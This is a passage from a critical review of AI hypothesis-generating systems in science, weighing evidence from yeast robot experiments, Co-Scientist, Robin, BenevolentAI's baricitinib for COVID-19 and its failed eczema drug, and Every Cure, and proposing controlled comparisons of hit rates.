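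The lithium hypothesis was one of those that failed. The extra arginine entered the cells but did not improve their growth. Low arginine accompanied low resistance but did not cause it, which is a risk with any hypothesis that bases a treatment on an association.

A prediction could be correct even when its explanation was wrong. Extra glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, as predicted, but it did not raise the glutamate level inside the cells, which was the proposed intermediate step. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that the effect came from something the cells made from the glutamate. Only one of the nine hypotheses, that arginine makes caffeine more toxic, was right about both the intermediate step and the outcome.

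The control experiments raise a further doubt. For each hypothesis, the system also tested an amino acid that its model did not connect with the stress. This control significantly changed the stressed yeast's growth in all seven initial experiments, while the amino acids the rules had picked did so in only five. Adding almost any amino acid to stressed yeast seems to change its growth, so an effect alone is little evidence for the rules. However, Brunnsåker and colleagues show that the chosen amino acid sometimes had a larger effect than the control, or a different one.

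One of the three successes came from the system's own measurements rather than the original rules. After an earlier experiment, a statistical model picked out the compound aminoadipate from the yeast's chemical profile, and the next experiment confirmed that aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. This is a good argument for connecting such systems to a laboratory.

### A battery layer from a hackathon

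*From Knowledge to Action* (2026), the joint report by participants in a hackathon held on 11 and 12 September 2025, describes a promising system for materials science called the Neurosymbolic Hypothesis Engine (NSHE). NSHE combines a small language model with other neural networks and facts retrieved from a symbolic store, and scores hypotheses for plausibility, novelty and testability.

The team reports that NSHE predicted a useful interlayer for batteries made of lithium, silicon and oxygen. The interlayer is a thin film between two parts of the battery, meant to help current cross between them. The team says experiments showed that it cut resistance at the boundary by 80% and doubled stability.

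An 80% improvement in stability would be valuable, but the report gives the claim only one sentence. It omits the laboratory, the type of battery, the number of cells, how stability was defined and measured, and the baseline for the 80% figure. An improvement of that size over an untreated boundary might be routine, while the same improvement over the best existing interlayer would be important. Battery researchers had already worked with lithium silicates, so the novelty of the idea also needs checking. The team lists a pipeline for experimental validation as future work. Until someone publishes the methods, the interlayer is a lead for a battery laboratory to follow up rather than a confirmed prediction.

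### Co-Scientist and Robin

Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, are two well-known systems that produce explained hypotheses without graph reasoning. They rely on language models that search the literature, and they justify their proposals in prose. Both appeared as preprints in 2025 and in journals in 2026.

In Co-Scientist, some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament of simulated debates ranks them. The preprint reports using the system to search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Specialists chose five of its suggestions for testing, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. There was already evidence that some of the successful drugs acted against this cancer. There was no such evidence for KIRA6, which the system proposed in a further round, but it also inhibited the cells.

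Co-Scientist's most widely reported success was matching an unpublished discovery by José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London. They had found that certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species by using tails from different viruses. When they asked Co-Scientist how the DNA spreads, its top-ranked hypothesis was the same mechanism. However, it had access to an earlier article by the group that contained an important part of the answer.

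Robin looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. Human scientists ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and chose further candidates. The best candidate was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan, which greatly increased debris clearance in cultured cells. The result confirms a step in Robin's explanation but doesn't show that the drug preserves sight.

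Both systems therefore have laboratory results at least as good as those of the graph-based systems, which counts against the idea that explained hypotheses need a graph or rules to succeed. Olivier Elemento notes in a commentary on the two journal papers that their confirmed hypotheses mostly recombine published facts, such as known drug mechanisms. This is a weak criticism, since Swanson's hypotheses did the same. But it means that language models can now do the job that literature graphs were designed for.

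According to King's survey, neither system has a fully automated laboratory, and both can make things up. He argues that AI scientists should be neuro-symbolic because a purely neural system cannot guarantee valid logic or faithful records of its sources. Those are good reasons to want symbols when someone has to audit a result, but they don't show that symbols lead to more correct hypotheses. His group's latest experiments, in which three of nine directions were correct, don't show this either.

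### Baricitinib for COVID-19

The strongest single success came from a knowledge graph. In early February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI proposed in *The Lancet* that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, might help people with COVID-19. The drug blocks JAK1 and JAK2, two enzymes that pass on inflammatory signals inside cells.

Richardson, Robinson and colleagues (2022), some of whom work for the company, describe the search in *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib*. The company's graph combined relations that software had extracted from the literature with dozens of databases. AI algorithms estimated how reliable the relations were and filled gaps, and staff added what was known about the new virus. The graph mostly covers human biology, so they looked for human proteins that the virus exploits rather than for weaknesses in the virus itself.

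A cluster of linked proteins suggested that the virus enters cells by endocytosis, in which the cell's outer membrane folds around a particle and carries it inside. The enzymes AAK1 and GAK help control this process. The staff therefore searched for approved drugs that might block viral entry as well as inflammation, which gave two chains:

baricitinib –inhibits→ AAK1 –helps control→ endocytosis –admits→ coronavirus

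baricitinib –inhibits→ JAK1 and JAK2 –pass on→ inflammatory signals –damage→ lungs

Two other drugs, ruxolitinib and fedratinib, fitted the same pattern. The staff rejected them because patients could not tolerate doses high enough to block AAK1, whereas ordinary doses of baricitinib should be enough. People who understood pharmacology therefore made the choice based on dose, which most graphs leave out. They used the graph to reach their hypothesis, so their explanation accurately describes, at least in outline, where it came from.

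*Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors* notes that Sorrell and colleagues had already measured strong binding between baricitinib and AAK1 in 2016. As with fish oil, the contribution was to connect existing findings.

Randomised trials then tested baricitinib. The review *COVID-19* reports that in one trial, ACTT-2, patients who received baricitinib with the antiviral remdesivir recovered about a day sooner than those on remdesivir alone, with no effect on deaths. The benefit was larger among patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask. *The 15-Months Clinical Experience of SARS-CoV-2* gives their recovery times as 10 days with both drugs and 18 with remdesivir alone.

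*Mechanism of Action of Small-Molecule Agents in Ongoing Clinical Trials for SARS-CoV-2* reports that in another trial, 8% of patients on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo. In 2022, the British RECOVERY trial of more than 8,000 patients found a smaller difference, with 12% dying on baricitinib and 14% without it. Many of its patients were already taking other anti-inflammatory drugs, so baricitinib could add less benefit. The World Health Organization strongly recommends the drug for patients with severe COVID-19.

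### Whether baricitinib worked for the stated reason

The trials show that baricitinib helps, but not which chain is responsible. The first laboratory tests seemed to support both. *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence‐predicted testing in COVID‐19 patients* (Stebbing, Krishnan and colleagues, 2020) reports that baricitinib binds AAK1 nearly as tightly as it binds JAK1 and JAK2. The team included staff of BenevolentAI and of the drug's maker, Eli Lilly. In small balls of human liver cells, the drug cut the amount of virus by 30–40%. Four patients in Milan also improved on it, but the study had no control group, and many patients with COVID-19 recover anyway.

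Later evidence favours the inflammation chain. *Two Years into the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes an experiment in which baricitinib reduced inflammation and damage in the lungs of infected monkeys but did not reduce the amount of virus in their airways. It also reports that the drug blocked the virus in lab-grown liver tissue but not in two other cell types, one of which, A549, comes from the human lung, where blocking the virus would matter most.

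The timing of the benefit also suggests that it comes from reducing inflammation rather than blocking viral entry. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the virus is often already declining by the time patients reach hospital with severe disease, and that the only drugs shown to reduce deaths among hospital patients in randomised trials were anti-inflammatory. Dexamethasone, a steroid that nobody proposed as a way to block viral entry, also saves lives.

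Comparing baricitinib with similar drugs could help distinguish the two chains. Stebbing and colleagues found that tofacitinib, another JAK inhibitor, does not bind AAK1 strongly. In a Brazilian trial of 289 hospital patients, 18% of those on tofacitinib died or developed respiratory failure, compared with 29% on placebo, which suggests that a JAK inhibitor can help without blocking AAK1. But a trial of ruxolitinib, which also blocks JAK1 and JAK2, found no benefit. The trials enrolled different patients, so neither result is conclusive, and baricitinib may still have a small antiviral effect in people.

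The anti-inflammatory half of the explanation therefore had the best support, but it was also the more ordinary half, since doctors were already trying many anti-inflammatory drugs against COVID-19. The prediction about viral entry was more unusual, and it was the reason for choosing baricitinib over ruxolitinib and fedratinib. If that prediction was wrong, BenevolentAI's choice of a good drug rested partly on a mistake. As with the Albany trial of fish oil, the evidence supported the hypothesis without confirming everything in its explanation.

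### BenevolentAI's eczema drug and Every Cure

BenevolentAI's next clinical test was of BEN-2293, a new eczema treatment applied to the skin. The drug blocks Trk receptors, a family of proteins that the company had chosen as targets using its platform and expected to drive both itching and inflammation. In April 2023 the company announced that the drug had proved safe in a phase 2a trial but had not reduced either symptom significantly more than placebo.

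BEN-2293 was a harder test than baricitinib in some ways, because it was a new molecule and nobody had shown that blocking its targets helps patients. Most new drugs fail in trials, so neither this failure nor baricitinib's success settles whether the knowledge-graph method works. But the eczema hypothesis also came with a double mechanism that seemed convincing before the trial, and any case for the method that cites the company's success should include this failure too.

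A larger record may come from Every Cure, an American non-profit that the physician David Fajgenbaum co-founded in 2022. It uses a biomedical knowledge graph and machine learning to score approved drugs against thousands of diseases, and medical staff review the promising pairs. In 2024 the US government agency ARPA-H awarded it $48.3 million to develop the system.

In 2025, Fajgenbaum's team published an encouraging case of a patient with a severe form of Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder, who had run out of treatment options. The team's model ranked adalimumab, an arthritis drug, highly for the disease, and laboratory work supported the choice by implicating the inflammatory protein that the drug blocks. The patient went into remission. One patient without a control can't establish that a drug works, but a lasting recovery in someone so ill is a good reason to run a trial.

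Some of Every Cure's treatments may succeed without showing that its graph-based scores can predict which untested ideas will work. One of its programmes promotes injecting the anaesthetic lidocaine around breast tumours before surgery. The main evidence is an Indian trial of about 1,600 women, published in 2023, in which the injection improved survival. Wider use might save many lives, but the trial came first, so that benefit would not validate the scores. To show that the scores are predictive, Every Cure would have to publish its high-scoring drug-disease pairs before anyone tests them and report failures as well as successes.

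### Hit rates with and without the symbols

None of the laboratory or clinical studies described here compared a system's hit rate with and without its graph, rules or logic. BenevolentAI did not run a parallel search without its graph, and Brunnsåker and colleagues did not have the language model propose hypotheses without the rules. These studies therefore did not test the fifth premise, even where they succeeded individually.

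The published success rates can't be compared directly. Adam confirmed 12 of 20 hypotheses, and Co-Scientist's first leukaemia test succeeded with three of five drugs. Members of King's group asked GPT-4, without any logic system, for pairs of drugs that might work together against breast cancer cells. They reported in 2025 that three of the first 12 pairs did better than the positive-control pairs. Finding a yeast gene, killing cancer cells in a dish and predicting the direction of an effect differ greatly in difficulty, and the researchers chose which hypotheses to test in different ways.

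The closest comparisons use known answers instead of new experiments. TruthHypo found that a graph helped some language models and not others. ARIA, another project in *From Knowledge to Action*, tested a language model on 149 known relations between how a material is made and its properties. Simply adding outside knowledge lowered the model's performance by 20–35%. ARIA's more selective use of its graph recovered the loss, but the project's summary doesn't report that it did better than the model alone.

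Fang, Li and colleagues call the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal" in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review from the group that developed TxGNN. Researchers publish a few successes but seldom a controlled comparison, partly because biomedical tests are slow and expensive.

Robot laboratories make such a comparison practical. Brunnsåker and colleagues already have 1,933 hypotheses from their rules, and each test takes one plate of yeast and 20 hours of growth. They could test a sample of these against two other sets of amino acid and stress pairs, one proposed by a language model without the rules and one drawn at random. If 30% of the rule-based predictions and 15% of the others were correct, about 120 tests in each set would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The random set matters most because the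 control amino acids had an effect in all seven initial experiments.
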